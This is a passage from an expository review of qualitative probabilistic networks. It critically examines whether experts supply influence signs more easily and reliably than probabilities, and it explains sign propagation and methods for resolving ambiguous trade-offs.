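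In *The Practicability of Situational Signs for QPNs*, Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij add a situational sign, which describes the influence in the network's current state. With 90% of tumours in the lower two-thirds, the situational sign for distant spread would be a plus. It would change to a minus if new evidence lowered that figure below 12.5%.

Other influences have no sign because one of the variables has no natural order. In the oesophagus network, a tumour can be polyp-shaped, scirrhous (hard and fibrous) or ulcerating, and none of these shapes is obviously higher than another. A model builder can impose an order, perhaps from the least to the most dangerous, but every sign involving that variable then depends on this choice. Even yes/no variables need a convention. If we replaced "has a second illness" with "has no second illness", the minus on C → B would become a plus.

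Influences without a constant direction are common. The finished numbers of the oesophagus network imply a plus on 32 of its 59 arrows, a minus on 12 and a question mark on 15. In ALARM, a well-known network for monitoring patients, 20 of the 46 arrows have a question mark. Some of these question marks may come from the order in which the model builders happened to list a variable's values. Both networks also have many arrows with a definite sign, which is consistent with Zhou, Fenton and Zhu's finding of influences with a constant direction in every practical network they studied.

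The reasons for the question marks differ between the two networks. In ALARM, the arrows with a question mark cover 108 settings of the other parents, and in 70 of these the influence has a definite sign (positive, negative or zero). An expert who said when the direction changes could recover most of the missing signs. In the oesophagus network, the influence has a definite sign in only 11 of 49 settings. The other 38 have no sign even with every other parent fixed, either because neither distribution dominates the other or because the effect rises and then falls. Asking the oncologists when the direction changes would not provide signs for these settings.

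A question mark also weakens the other signs on the same variable. Feelders and van der Gaag show that it splits the table into parts, and the signs don't order entries from different parts. If one of five yes/no parents has a question mark, the number of ordered pairs falls from 211 to 130.

### Asking for signs in practice

The elicitor can describe the cases and ask the expert to put them in order, instead of asking for a sign directly. Feelders and van der Gaag mention a technique for eliciting such orders. In the recovery example, the order from least to most likely to recover is untreated with a second illness, untreated without one, treated with one, treated without one. This gives both signs. It also shows that treated patients with a second illness do better than untreated patients without one, which the signs alone don't determine. The expert never has to judge whether an effect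 holds "regardless of everything else", because the elicitor can check that from the order. Sorting 32 cases would take a long time, so the method suits two or three parents at a time.

An order can also determine the signs of synergies. The lymph nodes in the neck are most likely to be affected by an upper tumour with nearby spread, followed by upper with distant spread, lower with distant spread, and lower with nearby spread. This order is enough to settle all five questions about the two parents. Distant spread lowers the probability for upper tumours and raises it for lower ones. By definition, the additive synergy is therefore positive, and the product synergy is positive when the neck nodes are affected and negative when they are not.

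When both directions are constant, one answer can still make another question unnecessary. Suppose the expert has said that treatment helps, that a second illness hurts, and that treatment helps more when there is no second illness. The product synergy for patients who don't recover must then be positive, so the elicitor only has to ask for its sign in those who do.

van der Gaag and Helsper (2004), in *Defining Classes of Influences for the Acquisition of Probability Constraints*, make systematic use of such dependencies. They define a small number of classes of influence and base an efficient method of questioning on them. Their research group at Utrecht also designed a procedure that guides the model builder through the questions, using an analysis of which combinations of answers are possible, so that earlier answers rule out later questions. The group tried this procedure in neonatology,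 the medical care of newborn babies, and reported its initial experiences. Such a trial can show that experts are able to answer the questions, but checking whether the signs are right would require patient records or a second source of knowledge.

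## Are signs easier and more reliable than numbers?

Researchers who recommend starting with signs usually say that experts find them easier to give than numbers and get them right more often. "Easier" can mean that a question takes less time or that the expert minds it less, so they are making up to three claims, any of which could be true without the others. An oncologist may be much happier saying "worse" than "15%" and still be wrong about the direction.

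### Where the claim comes from

Renooij and van der Gaag write that signs are "known to require considerably less effort from domain experts" than numbers. In *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons write slightly more cautiously that signs tend to require less effort. Researchers were still repeating this claim in 2018.

Both of these papers cite only *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) for this claim. Druzdzel and Henrion present an algorithm that uses signs alone to work out whether a new observation raises or lowers the probability of every other variable. In their abstract, they say it will run fast on large networks and help explain a model's reasoning to people, but they mention no interviews with experts and no timings. The algorithm saves computation, which has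 no bearing on how hard an expert has to work to supply the signs.

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (1991) drew on a study of how people reason under uncertainty. It led them to propose explaining a model's conclusion by tracing the direction of change through the network. This suggests that people can follow an argument made of signs, but supplying the signs for a new model is a different task.

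Druzdzel and van der Gaag infer from the way experts talk that signs are easy to give. They write that experts can state qualitative information "with conviction and clarity, and hence with little cognitive effort". They report no test of this, and the inference from conviction and clarity to little effort is doubtful. Friedman's national security officials must have felt some conviction when they answered 0% or 100%, yet more than a quarter of those answers were wrong.

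Druzdzel and van der Gaag also call qualitative information more robust, and they planned to build this into their software. When an expert's statements contradicted each other, the program would suggest revising those likely to be least robust, usually the numbers. If the sign was wrong, this could lead the expert to change correct numbers. In the example of the lymph nodes in the neck, an oncologist who thinks of her average patient would give distant spread a plus. If she then correctly gave 95% and 100% for tumours in the upper third, the program would ask her to reconsider those numbers.

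Feelders and van der Gaag (2005), in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences*, write that evidence "is building up" that experts feel more comfortable with qualitative knowledge. They cite Druzdzel's doctoral thesis and *Designing a Procedure for the Acquisition of Probability Constraints for Bayesian Networks* (Helsper, van der Gaag and Groenendaal, 2004), which presents the questioning procedure that the Utrecht group tried in neonatology. The claim that experts feel more comfortable is more modest than the claim that they need less effort, but first experiences with a procedure in one field are still weak support for it.

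Each of these papers has van der Gaag or Druzdzel as an author, so the repeated sentence reflects the experience of a small circle of researchers rather than a series of independent findings. That is no reason to disbelieve the papers, and van der Gaag's team had spent years interviewing oncologists.

### Thirty-eight pig experts

The same group later published some data on reliability. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, describes a network for the early detection of classical swine fever, a highly infectious viral disease of pigs. The network had 32 variables, and a single Dutch expert had supplied all of its more than 1,100 probabilities. Since vets across Europe were meant to use it, the team wanted to know whether experts in other countries would give similar probabilities.

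Between December 2006 and May 2007, the team met 38 experts at project meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Britain, Italy and Poland. The experts ranged from vets in pig practice to researchers who run experiments on the disease. At each meeting, they heard a lecture about the network, saw a demonstration of the task, and then answered written questions by marking the same scale of words and numbers that the oncologists had used.

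The team asked for twelve probabilities and published the results for six, saying that the other six were similar. Four of the published results concern the tear marks of conjunctivitis in pigs in the early stages of swine fever that also have a respiratory infection, an intestinal infection, both or neither. The other two concern snivelling in pigs with or without an infection of the mucous membranes in the upper airways.

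| Probability of | Dutch expert | Average of the other experts | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| tear marks, no other infection | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.15–0.95 |
| tear marks, intestinal infection | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15–0.85 |
| tear marks, respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.10–1.00 |
| tear marks, both infections | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.20–1.00 |
| snivelling, with mucous infection | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26–1.00 |
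| snivelling, without mucous infection | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05–0.96 |

The experts hardly agreed on any of the numbers. When the team grouped the answers for each probability into intervals of ten percentage points, the most common interval contained only 27% to 47% of them. The network uses the Dutch expert's two answers about snivelling, both of which lie outside the range of the other experts' answers.

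Some of this disagreement may come from how the experts read the question rather than from different beliefs about pigs. The Dutch expert, who had worked on the network for more than two years, had learned to treat anything a question didn't mention as unknown, whereas the others may have assumed that the rest of the pig was normal. Experts in the same room may also have influenced one another. In one country, all five experts put the probability of tear marks without another infection between 0.60 and 0.80, while in another the answers of seven experts ranged from 0.15 to 0.79. Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest that somebody remarking aloud that a case was quite likely could have brought a group's answers closer together.

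### The order of the answers

The team then looked at the order of each expert's answers. They expected tear marks to be least likely with no other infection, more likely with an intestinal infection, more likely still with a respiratory one, and most likely with both. They also expected a pig with infected mucous membranes to be more likely to snivel than one without.

The expected order held in 18 of the 29 complete series of numbers for tear marks (62%) and in 28 of the 29 for snivelling (97%). In the other snivelling series, the expert gave 0.40 with the infection and 0.50 without it. The team concluded that qualitative information is more robust than numbers.

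The experts clearly weren't guessing. Four different numbers in random order would match a given order one time in 24, so chance alone would produce about one match in 29 series. Two numbers would match half the time, but the probability of getting at least 28 matches out of 29 by chance is about 1 in 18 million.

The baseline is too low, though, because the team counted ties as matches. An expert who gave the same answer to all four questions about tear marks would have matched the expected order, and the Dutch expert did match it with only two different answers. Ties must have been common, since 16 of the 31 answers about tear marks without another infection sit exactly on a labelled point of the scale. If experts picked one of the seven labels at random for each question, about 9% of the series about tear marks and 57% of those about snivelling would match the expected order. The experts'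 actual results were still far better.

A few experts had circled the words on the scale instead of marking the line, which gave the team ten more complete series, five on each topic. Three of the five series on tear marks and all five on snivelling followed the expected order. These proportions are almost the same as for the numbers, so there is no sign that experts who answer in words keep the order better.

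### What the orders say about signs

The expected order for tear marks contains two signs, a plus for respiratory infection and a plus for intestinal infection. Each sign stands for two comparisons, because the infection must raise the probability of tear marks whether or not the other infection is present. The order also ranks intestinal infection below respiratory infection, which neither sign implies. Some of the 11 failures might therefore have agreed with both signs and broken only this ranking.

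Eleven series of answers contradicted at least one sign. In seven of them, the answer for a pig with no other infection was higher than one of the other three answers. In the other four, the answer for a pig with both infections was lower than the answer for a pig with respiratory infection alone. If the team had used these experts' numbers to fill in the tables, 11 of the 29 tables would have had a minus or a question mark where the team expected a plus.

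The problem seems to lie with the intestinal infection. A respiratory infection raised the average answer in five of the six countries and left it unchanged in the sixth. An intestinal infection lowered it in four of the six, although mostly by only one to three percentage points. The experts may not be at fault, since an intestinal infection has no obvious connection with a pig's eyes, and the Dutch expert's own answers imply that it makes no difference. When an expert believes that two probabilities are equal and marks them by hand on separate lines, one mark will be slightly higher than the other, and about half the time the difference will have the wrong sign.

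van der Gaag and colleagues point out that six of the 11 failures came from adjusting by the wrong amount and not in the wrong direction. They had asked about no other infection, then respiratory, then intestinal, then both. So the expected answers go up, then down, then up again, and the 18 experts who managed this can't simply have marked each line a little higher than the last. In the six cases, the expert moved in the right direction each time but went too far down or not far enough up, and so ended on the wrong side of an earlier answer. This is a fair description of how the errors arose, but the finished table still has the wrong sign. A sign covers every row, including pairs of rows that the expert never compared directly.

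The answers from one country also cast doubt on the directions. Experts in that country, identified only as country C, gave much lower probabilities of tear marks than the other experts. They told the team, "we don't have CSF [classical swine fever] in our country". But a moderator had translated the questions for them, and a native speaker who later listened to the recording thought the translation was poor. The team suspects these experts gave the probability that a pig would have no tear marks.

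If that is right, we can correct their averages by subtracting them from 1:

| Other infection | Country C's average | Corrected | Averages in the other five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56–0.75 |
| intestinal | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.74 |
| respiratory | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.70–0.80 |
| both | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.75–0.82 |

The correction brings three of the four numbers close to those of the other countries but completely reverses the order. On this reading, country C's experts roughly agreed with everyone else about the levels and disagreed about the directions, which is the opposite of the study's conclusion. Some of them may have understood the question and others not, so we shouldn't read too much into averages of five or six people. But any series from country C among the 18 successes is suspect.

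### What the study can't show

The team asked experts only for numbers and worked out the signs afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have done better or worse if asked "does a respiratory infection make tear marks more likely?" It does show that an elicitor who collects numbers can get the signs from them without asking anything more, however unreliable the numbers are.

The team didn't measure time either, and had no data on real pigs to check the answers against. They chose the expected order themselves, using what they knew about the disease, so "correct" means that an expert agreed with the team. The expected answer for snivelling is also close to common sense, since most people who had never seen a sick pig would guess that an infected nose makes snivelling more likely.

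Anchoring could explain much of the contrast between the experts' widely varying numbers and their consistent directions. Van der Gaag and colleagues think that each expert gave a first answer from memory, which varied a lot between people, and then adjusted it up or down for the later answers. Experts who start at 0.15 and 0.75 can make the same adjustments and get the same order while disagreeing about every number. The experts' knowledge of the directions could still be real. But the same initial error would then affect all four of an expert's numbers, so the variation in four rows of the table would be evidence of only one disagreement.

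Errors shared by two rows cancel when an expert compares them, and this alone makes directions more dependable than levels. Suppose an expert gives the four recovery rates in the treatment example separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among patients without a second illness, treatment raises recovery from 0.5 to 0.9, and she would reverse those two rows only about twice in a thousand attempts. Among untreated patients, a second illness lowers recovery from 0.5 to 0.4, and she would reverse those rows about 24% of the time. If she were also 10 points too low on every row, neither reversal rate would change. Her directions are therefore more reliable for large effects than for small ones, even though the example assumes no special skill at qualitative judgement.

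*Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, a 2012 version of the study by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, is more cautious about causes. The team writes that only more controlled experiments could establish why the numbers differed so much. "Pending experimental evidence", they propose that experts first agree on the order of a set of related probabilities and then give the numbers in that order, starting if possible from one reliable figure from the literature or from data. This would prevent the six errors of adjustment, but it uses directions to improve the numbers rather than replace them.

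### Experiments on judging dependence

Risk analysts have studied a similar problem. They need to know how strongly two uncertain quantities are related, and often they can only ask experts. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the methods for eliciting these judgements and the few experiments that compare them.

An elicitor can ask for a correlation coefficient directly, or for a conditional probability, such as the probability that a man's weight is above the median if his height is. An answer above 50% means a positive relation, below 50% a negative one, and 50% none. She can also describe two men drawn at random, the first taller than the second, and ask how likely it is that the first is also heavier. If that probability is P, Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, is 2P − 1, so an answer of 80% gives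 0.6.

Each answer to these questions gives the direction of a relation as well as its strength. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six such methods with MBA students who had some basic training in statistics, using pairs such as height and weight or a share and a stock index. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities, such as the chance that height and weight are both in the bottom fifth, were the least accurate, and the correlations calculated from them were often impossible.

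Morales Nápoles and colleagues compared two of the methods by asking 14 experts who had studied statistics about the relation between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air in Alabama. The three most accurate experts had all given correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better when the researchers averaged the results for each method and each version of their model. The versions differed, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

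These experiments provide little support for the idea that less numerical questions get better answers. People often estimate a correlation, an abstract number that nobody can observe, at least as well as quantities they can picture. Werner and colleagues write that findings on direct and indirect questions often conflict, and that there is too little research on how wording affects the answers.

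They also list a bias that affects judgements of direction. In illusory correlation, people see a relation between two unrelated things, often because examples where both occur come easily to mind. A doctor who remembers several striking patients with a rare symptom and a bad outcome may be sure that one makes the other more likely, and give a plus where the correct sign is zero.

Even a perfect result in these experiments would not transfer directly to signs. The participants considered only two variables, height and weight, and never had to ask whether the direction holds regardless of everything else. When a variable has five yes/no parents, the sign for one parent covers 16 comparisons, one for each combination of the other four parents' values. The pig experts agreed with the team almost every time when a sign involved one comparison, but in only 62% of cases when it involved four.

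### Right direction, wrong size

Some calibration studies allow a more direct check because they show both the direction and the size of changes in estimates. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the American practitioners' median estimates were too high throughout but nearly always moved in the right direction. The median rose after a positive test result for all four conditions. After a negative result, it fell for three and stayed at 5% for breast cancer.

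This group would have done very well if asked only for the direction. But anyone can guess from the word "positive" that a positive test makes the disease more likely. The figures are also medians, which don't show the individuals who got the direction wrong.

But Friedman's officials and the doctors who judged possible pneumonia patients were also better at ranking than at putting a number on each item.

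This is the best argument that directions are more accurate than numbers, but the doctors and officials were ranking whole cases or statements. A sign describes one influence with everything else held fixed. Also, none of them answered a question about direction alone.

Only one of Maaskant and Druzdzel's two dozen students seems to have mixed up the helpful and harmful inputs. That is encouraging, but the students had just watched their fictional device work 160 times, and each input's effect always had the same direction. The oncologists had neither advantage, and hospital records cast doubt on some of the trends they gave.

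A small extension of such an experiment would test the claim properly. One group of participants would give only directions and another only probabilities for the same inputs, and the researchers would time both groups. They could then derive directions from the probabilities, as the swine fever team did, and compare which group got more directions right. The device should include some inputs with weak effects, and at least one that helps in some conditions and harms in others, because large and constant effects are easy to judge.

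### Does a sign take less time?

With the scale of words and numbers, the oncologists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, or one about every 20 seconds. A sign therefore has to be very quick to beat a number question for question. It gains most of its advantage from the smaller number of questions. We can work out how long an expert could spend on each sign before the signs took as long as the whole table:

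| Yes/no parents | Time for the table at 20 seconds a number | Signs needed | Break-even time per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 2 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 5 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 5.7 hours | 10 | 34 minutes |

Signs are bound to be faster than numbers for a variable with ten parents, but for a variable with two it depends on how the expert answers. An expert who replies "yes, that makes it worse" needs a few seconds, while one who takes the definition seriously has to look for a type of patient in whom the influence reverses, and 40 seconds is not long for that. The claim that signs take less effort is therefore most convincing when the expert doesn't check them, which is also when they are least trustworthy.

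The method of asking for numbers matters just as much. Lotteries may need five choices for each probability, so almost any question about direction is quick by comparison. Most comparisons that favour signs are with numbers in general, not with a particular method of collecting them.

If the finished model needs numbers anyway, eliciting signs as well takes extra time. The part of the oesophagus network about the tumour has 59 arrows. At two minutes each, their signs would take about two hours, in addition to the ten hours the oncologists spent on the probabilities. That extra time may be worthwhile if the signs reveal mistakes in the graph or reduce how many numbers the expert has to assess.

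### Do experts prefer to give signs?

The claim that experts are more comfortable with signs than with numbers has the most support, although most of it is anecdotal. Experts have complained about numbers in many projects. The oncologists switched on their own from percentages to statements such as "10% worse off", which combine a direction with a rough size.

Experts sometimes object to the quantity they are asked about rather than to giving a number. Werner and colleagues describe studies in the nuclear sector in which experts refused to estimate transfer coefficients, which are quantities inside a model that nobody can observe. The analysts instead asked them to estimate quantities they could imagine measuring. For example, in a model of how a plume of pollution spreads downwind, the width at distance x is A × xᴮ. Few people have any feeling for A or B, but an expert can estimate the width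 at several distances. If she says 80 metres at one kilometre and 500 metres at ten, the analyst can calculate that B is about 0.8.

The pig experts also mostly gave numbers when asked, even though they had only a short demonstration as training. Of the 68 complete series, 58 were marks on the line and ten were circled words. The problem in country C was instead that the experts had no experience of the disease. Asking them about direction would not have made up for that, and might have hidden the gap by letting them give an answer that sounded reasonable.

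Comfort also matters in practice, because experts who dislike the questions may stop answering them. But it is a poor guide to accuracy. Putting words beside the probability scale made students more certain of their answers but no more accurate.

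## Reasoning with signs before any number is set

Signs can be useful even if they save the expert no time. Once every arrow has a sign, a program can work out whether a new observation makes each other variable more or less likely. The model builder can show these predictions to the expert and correct the graph before asking for any probabilities.

### Chains and parallel paths

Suppose that A influences B, B influences C, and nothing else connects A to C. For yes/no variables,

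Pr(c | a) − Pr(c | not a) = [Pr(c | b) − Pr(c | not b)] × [Pr(b | a) − Pr(b | not a)]

for every setting of the other parents. The effect of A on C is the product of two effects, so its sign is the product of their signs. For example, antibiotics make typhoid less likely and typhoid makes a good appetite less likely, so antibiotics make a good appetite more likely. The rule for chains is:

| Chain | + | − | 0 | ? |
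|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

When two paths lead from A to C, their effects combine like numbers in a sum:

| Parallel paths | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A trade-off between a plus and a minus gives a question mark because the result depends on which effect is larger, and the signs don't show size. Combining signs along a chain never creates a question mark, but one already in the chain carries through unless another sign in the chain is zero.

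An influence between two yes/no variables has the same sign in both directions, so the calculation can also run against an arrow, for example from a symptom back to a disease. A path through a common effect counts only when we know something about that effect. The path's sign is then the sign of the product synergy between the two causes, which is usually negative.

Henrion and Druzdzel illustrate this with a man called Harry, who starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw marks on the furniture and then hears a small dog barking. The barking makes a dog more likely (+). A dog would explain the paw marks, so a cat becomes less likely (−). The arrow from cat to allergy has a plus (+), so an allergy becomes less likely too. Allergy and cold are competing explanations for the sneezing (−), so a cold becomes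 more likely. The product of +, −, + and − is a plus, so the barking is evidence of a cold.

The numerical results match the signs. With the probabilities in Henrion and Druzdzel's example, sneezing raises the chance of a cold from 8% to 52%, the paw marks lower it to about 27%, and the barking raises it to 44%.

Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about this puzzle. Most gave the directions easily, using almost no numbers. Some reasoned from one event to the next, as above. More often, though, people compared complete stories, such as "he has a cold and there is no cat". The sign calculation therefore follows only the less common way of reasoning.

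### The algorithm

The algorithm that Druzdzel and Henrion published in 1993 applies these rules to a whole network:

1. Give every variable the sign 0.
2. Give the newly observed variable a plus if it is true and a minus if it is false.
3. For each neighbour that the observation can affect, multiply the variable's sign by the sign on the arrow between them, using the table for chains.
4. Combine the result with the neighbour's current sign, using the table for parallel paths.
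5. If the neighbour's sign has changed, repeat steps 3 and 4 from there. Otherwise, go no further along this path.

The algorithm keeps a record of each path so that it never returns to a variable it has already passed on the way.

Sign propagation finishes quickly because each variable's sign can change at most twice. According to the table for parallel paths, a 0 can change to any other sign, a plus or minus can change only to a question mark, and a question mark never changes. A network of 40 variables therefore needs at most 80 changes. Renooij and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of arrows. The time for an exact calculation with probabilities can grow exponentially with the size of the network, although most realistic networks are manageable.

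### A worked fragment

Renooij and van der Gaag demonstrate the algorithm on an invented network of 14 variables. Six of them form a fragment with these arrows: B → C (+), C → K (+), K → L (+), K → M (−), L → N (+) and M → N (+). Suppose we learn that B is true:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observe B | enter + | B is + |
| B → C | + × + = + | C is + |
| C → K | + × + = + | K is + |
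| K → L | + × + = + | L is + |
| L → N | + × + = + | N is + for now |
| K → M | + × − = − | M is − |
| M → N | − × + = −, which meets the + already at N | N is ? |

B makes C, K and L more likely and M less likely. Its effect on N is positive through L and negative through M, so the sign of the overall effect is ambiguous (written "?"). Determining it requires some information about the strength of the two paths.

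If we learn that N is true instead, the fragment gives no direction for any of the other five variables, because we don't know which of two paths is stronger. L gets a plus directly from N but a minus through M and K (+ × − × +), so its sign is a question mark. M gets a plus directly and a minus through L and K, and K gets a plus through L and a minus through M, so their signs are question marks too. K then passes its question mark on to C and B. Each of the five variables may change sign twice, first to a plus or a minus and then to a question mark, which is the most the algorithm allows.

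### Checking the graph against what the expert knows

In the full network of 14 variables, observing B makes four other variables more likely and four less likely, leaves two unchanged and gives three a question mark. This single observation gives the expert ten definite predictions to accept or dispute, and her objections can reveal at least three kinds of mistake.

An expert can discover a missing arrow when the network gives a zero she doesn't believe. In a network of treatment, second illness and recovery, learning that a patient has a second illness gives a zero for treatment, meaning that the probability of treatment doesn't change. A doctor who knows that her hospital mostly treats patients with a second illness would object, and the model builder would add an arrow between second illness and treatment.

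A wrong sign reverses the prediction for the next variable and usually for those after it. If C → K were mistakenly given a minus sign, the predictions from observing B would have the wrong direction for K, L and M. The expert may overlook the mistake on the arrow but notice it at M, if M is a symptom she sees every day.

An expert can find a **wrong dependence** by comparing the network's predictions before and after an observation. Suppose the model builder had drawn the arrows in Harry's network from sneezing to cold and from sneezing to allergy. The network would then predict that a cold makes an allergy more likely when we don't know whether Harry is sneezing, and that the two are unrelated once we know he is. Both predictions are wrong, because a cold and an allergy are unrelated until we know that Harry is sneezing, and then either one makes the other less likely.

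Many wrong models still give the right directions, however. If L → N and M → N both had a minus, the predictions for B would be the same, including the question mark at N. The model builder can find this mistake only by entering K first and then L, because L then makes N less likely instead of more likely. The model builder would also not notice a missing plus arrow from B to K, since B already makes K more likely through C. To find it, they would have to enter C first and ask whether B still matters for K.

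Other mistakes pass all of these tests. A plus also covers the case of no effect, so an arrow that shouldn't be there can go unnoticed as long as its sign doesn't lead to a result the expert rejects. In ALARM, a patient-monitoring network, the arrows with a plus cover 59 settings of the other parents, and the influence is zero in 21 of them. A question mark at N is compatible with anything the expert says about N. Checking the directions of influences also doesn't test their sizes.

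The person who checks the predictions is often the one who supplied the signs. If she believes a symptom points to a disease when it doesn't, she will put the wrong sign on the arrow and then approve the prediction that follows from it. A second expert, or a few patient records, would make the check more independent. Renooij and van der Gaag argue that their approach finds mistakes in the graph early, but their example is an invented network, which can show how the check works but not how many mistakes it would find in a real model.

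### How question marks spread

The main weakness of reasoning with signs is that question marks, which stand for ambiguous signs, spread. In *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues write that an ambiguity will spread through most of a qualitative probabilistic network (QPN) even if only a very small part is truly ambiguous.

Their research group often uses a small invented example about antibiotics. Antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they also change the gut bacteria, which can cause diarrhoea too. Diarrhoea in turn can cause dehydration. The effect of antibiotics on diarrhoea is a minus through typhoid and a plus through the gut bacteria, so the combined sign is a question mark. Dehydration then gets a question mark as well, as would anything that follows from it.

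With the example's probabilities, antibiotics clearly reduce the chance of diarrhoea, from 35% to 9%. An expert who knew the field would probably say without hesitation that the cure matters more than the side effect, but she can't express this with plain signs. The proposed remedies all let her say more, which requires her to answer more questions.

### Strong and weak influences

*Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1999) divides influences into strong and weak with a cut-off α. An influence is strong if it changes the probability by at least α for every setting of the other parents, and weak if the change is at most α for every setting.

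If α = 0.30 in the antibiotics example, both influences on the path through typhoid are strong, because antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid by 0.34 and typhoid raises that of diarrhoea by about 0.80. Both influences on the path through gut bacteria are weak, because antibiotics raise the probability of a change in the bacteria by 0.05 and that change raises the probability of diarrhoea by about 0.15. The path through typhoid therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the path through the bacteria raises it by at most 0.09. The combined effect can't be positive, so its sign changes from a question mark to a minus.

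The expert sorts the arrows into strong and weak influences without having to name the cut-off between them. Every strong influence must then be at least as large as every weak one anywhere in the network, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on whether the patient has a second illness, and the illness lowers it by 0.1 or 0.3, depending on whether the patient is treated. Treatment has the larger effect on average, but no cut-off makes it strong and the illness weak, because treatment can have an effect as small as 0.2 and the illness can have one as large as 0.3.

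The method also resolves only some trade-offs. In the fragment with N, even if we observe K itself, N gets a definite sign in only two of the 16 ways of labelling the four arrows between K and N as strong or weak. In both, one path has two strong influences and the other has two weak ones.

The strength of an influence can also depend on its direction, as *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2006) explains. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and raises the chance of a cough from 10% to 90%. The chance of the disease is then about 0.1% in a patient without a cough and about 8% in a patient with one, so the cough's influence on the disease is much weaker than the disease's influence on the cough. The expert must therefore judge the strength of every arrow in both directions, or the program must treat the reverse strengths as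 unknown and settle fewer trade-offs. Judging both directions in ALARM, which has 46 arrows, takes 92 judgements instead of 46.

### Orders of magnitude

Two levels of strength may not be enough. In *Using Kappas as Indicators of Strength in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Renooij, Parsons and Pardieck let the expert give each arrow two whole numbers, p and q, called kappa values. These place the size of the influence between εᵖ⁺¹ and εᑫ, where ε is a small number such as 0.1, so higher kappas stand for weaker influences.

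In their version of the antibiotics example, the expert gives p = 1 and q = 0 for the effect of antibiotics on typhoid, and p = 2 and q = 0 for the effect of typhoid on diarrhoea. The path through typhoid then has a strength of at least ε² × ε³ = ε⁵. On the path through the gut bacteria, she gives p = 4 and q = 3 for the first arrow, and p = 5 and q = 3 for the second, so that path has a strength of at most ε³ × ε³ = ε⁶. If ε is 0.1, the helpful effect is at least ten times as large as the harmful one, and the sign for diarrhoea is a minus.

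The number of kappas grows only in proportion to the number of parents. A yes/no variable with ten yes/no parents needs 20 kappas, compared with 1,024 probabilities, although including reverse strengths would raise that number. But an expert who gives kappas is already estimating sizes, which using signs was meant to avoid.

The arithmetic also assumes that ε is extremely small. Separating differences of similar size, such as 0.34 and 0.15, takes a larger ε. The program must then widen its bounds each time it combines two paths, which keeps the results correct but makes them vaguer. It may also have to revisit variables many more times, because bounds change more often than signs do.

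### Signs for particular groups

Some influences get a question mark because their sign depends on the values of the other parents. Renooij and colleagues therefore let the expert give different signs for different values of those parents, which they call context-specific signs.

Their example, again with invented numbers, concerns surgery for oesophageal cancer. Surgery may remove the tumour, which improves the patient's chance of surviving the next year, but it may also cause a lung complication, which can be fatal. Plain signs therefore give a question mark for the effect of surgery on survival. But only smokers get the complication, so the expert can add that surgery has no effect on it in non-smokers. The path through the lungs then contributes a zero, and the sign for non-smokers becomes a plus. The overall question mark covered both a rise in non-smokers' chance of surviving the year,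 from 50% to 70%, and a fall in smokers' chance, from 50% to 24%.

Renooij and colleagues measured how much such signs could help in two real networks by working out the sign of each influence for every setting of the other parents. The share of settings with a question mark fell from 50% to 17% in ALARM and from 28% to 22% in the oesophagus network. They found similar results in networks for Wilson's disease and a heart defect.

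These figures come from the finished probabilities, so they show the most that an expert could achieve by giving every sign correctly. They also count question marks on single influences when the other parents are known. A user who asks about a distant variable may know few of those parents and may also face trade-offs between paths.

This could require many questions, since ALARM has 46 arrows but 218 settings. An expert can instead give a general sign and name only the exceptions. In an example with two other parents, four signs determine the signs for all nine combinations of known and unknown values. Exceptions can be hard to think of, however, since a doctor who has mostly operated on smokers may not notice that non-smokers are different.

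Context-specific signs help only when we know the context. For cases where we don't, *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2003) uses situational signs, which hold only in the network's current state. In the paper's invented example, a training session raises a fit person's chance of feeling well from 75% to 90% and lowers an unfit person's from 35% to 5%. If 40% of people are fit, training lowers the overall chance of feeling well from 51% to 39%, so the situational sign is negative.

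New evidence can invalidate this sign. The overall influence would become positive if more than about 67% of people were fit, but the program can't detect this threshold because the network has no numbers. It therefore relies on the additive synergy between training and fitness, which is positive because training does more for fit people. The minus remains valid if the evidence makes fitness less likely, but if fitness becomes more likely, the program has to replace the minus with a question mark and start again. Once we know whether the person is fit, the synergy gives a definite sign, plus for fit people and minus for unfit ones.

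For each arrow with a question mark, the expert has to give a situational sign and an additive synergy with every other parent. ALARM has 20 such arrows. The situational sign may be easier to give than an ordinary one, because it describes the average patient, whom doctors know best.

### Finding the comparison that matters

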